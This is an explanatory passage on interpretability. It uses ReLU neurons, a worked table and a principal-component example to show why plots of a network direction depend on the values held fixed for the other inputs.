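A direction's value, like a neuron's, is a function of all the network's inputs. Plotting it against one input therefore still requires choosing fixed values for the others, and the plot shows only the slice of the function at those values.

The two first-layer neurons that compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) illustrate this. Adding their outputs gives the direction (1, 1), whose value is |x₁ − x₂|. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (1, −1), whose value is x₁ − x₂. The table gives the values at x₁ = −1, 0 and 1 for three settings of x₂.

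| x₂ held at | First neuron alone | Direction (1, 1) | Direction (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | −2, −1, 0 |

With x₂ at −1, all three plots are identical. The other rows show that the response along the direction (1, 1) can rise, fall or form a V, so it is harder to describe than either neuron. The slices for the direction (1, −1) are parallel, so one slice gives its shape everywhere. A well-chosen direction can therefore remove an interaction, but it takes more than one slice to see this.

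A learned feature's threshold, like a neuron's, depends on what else is in the input. Suppose we plot the output of the tree detector, ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), against the strength of the tree, from 0 to 1. With no cat or car in the photograph, the output stays at zero until the tree's strength reaches about 0.71, then rises to 0.4. With a cat at full strength, it rises from the start and reaches 1.4. With both a cat and a car, it is already 1 when there is no tree.

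A different kind of plot moves along a direction in the layer's activations and shows each point as an image. This also requires choosing fixed values for the other directions. In their 2020 paper, Dey and colleagues took evenly spaced points between the lowest and highest values observed along one component, converted each point back into activations, and searched for an image that reproduced those activations. With principal components, leaving the other components at zero holds them at their average over the data.

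In the photograph example, with one feature in each photograph and all three equally common, cats and cars are at the low end of the second principal component and trees are at the high end. The first component averages 0 because cats and cars cancel. Holding it at 0 and moving to the low end of the second component gives the activations (0.5, 0.5), halfway between a cat and a car. No photograph in the data has these activations, which match a tree at 71% of full strength. An image made to reproduce them would show a tree, although every photograph at that end of the component contains a cat or a car.
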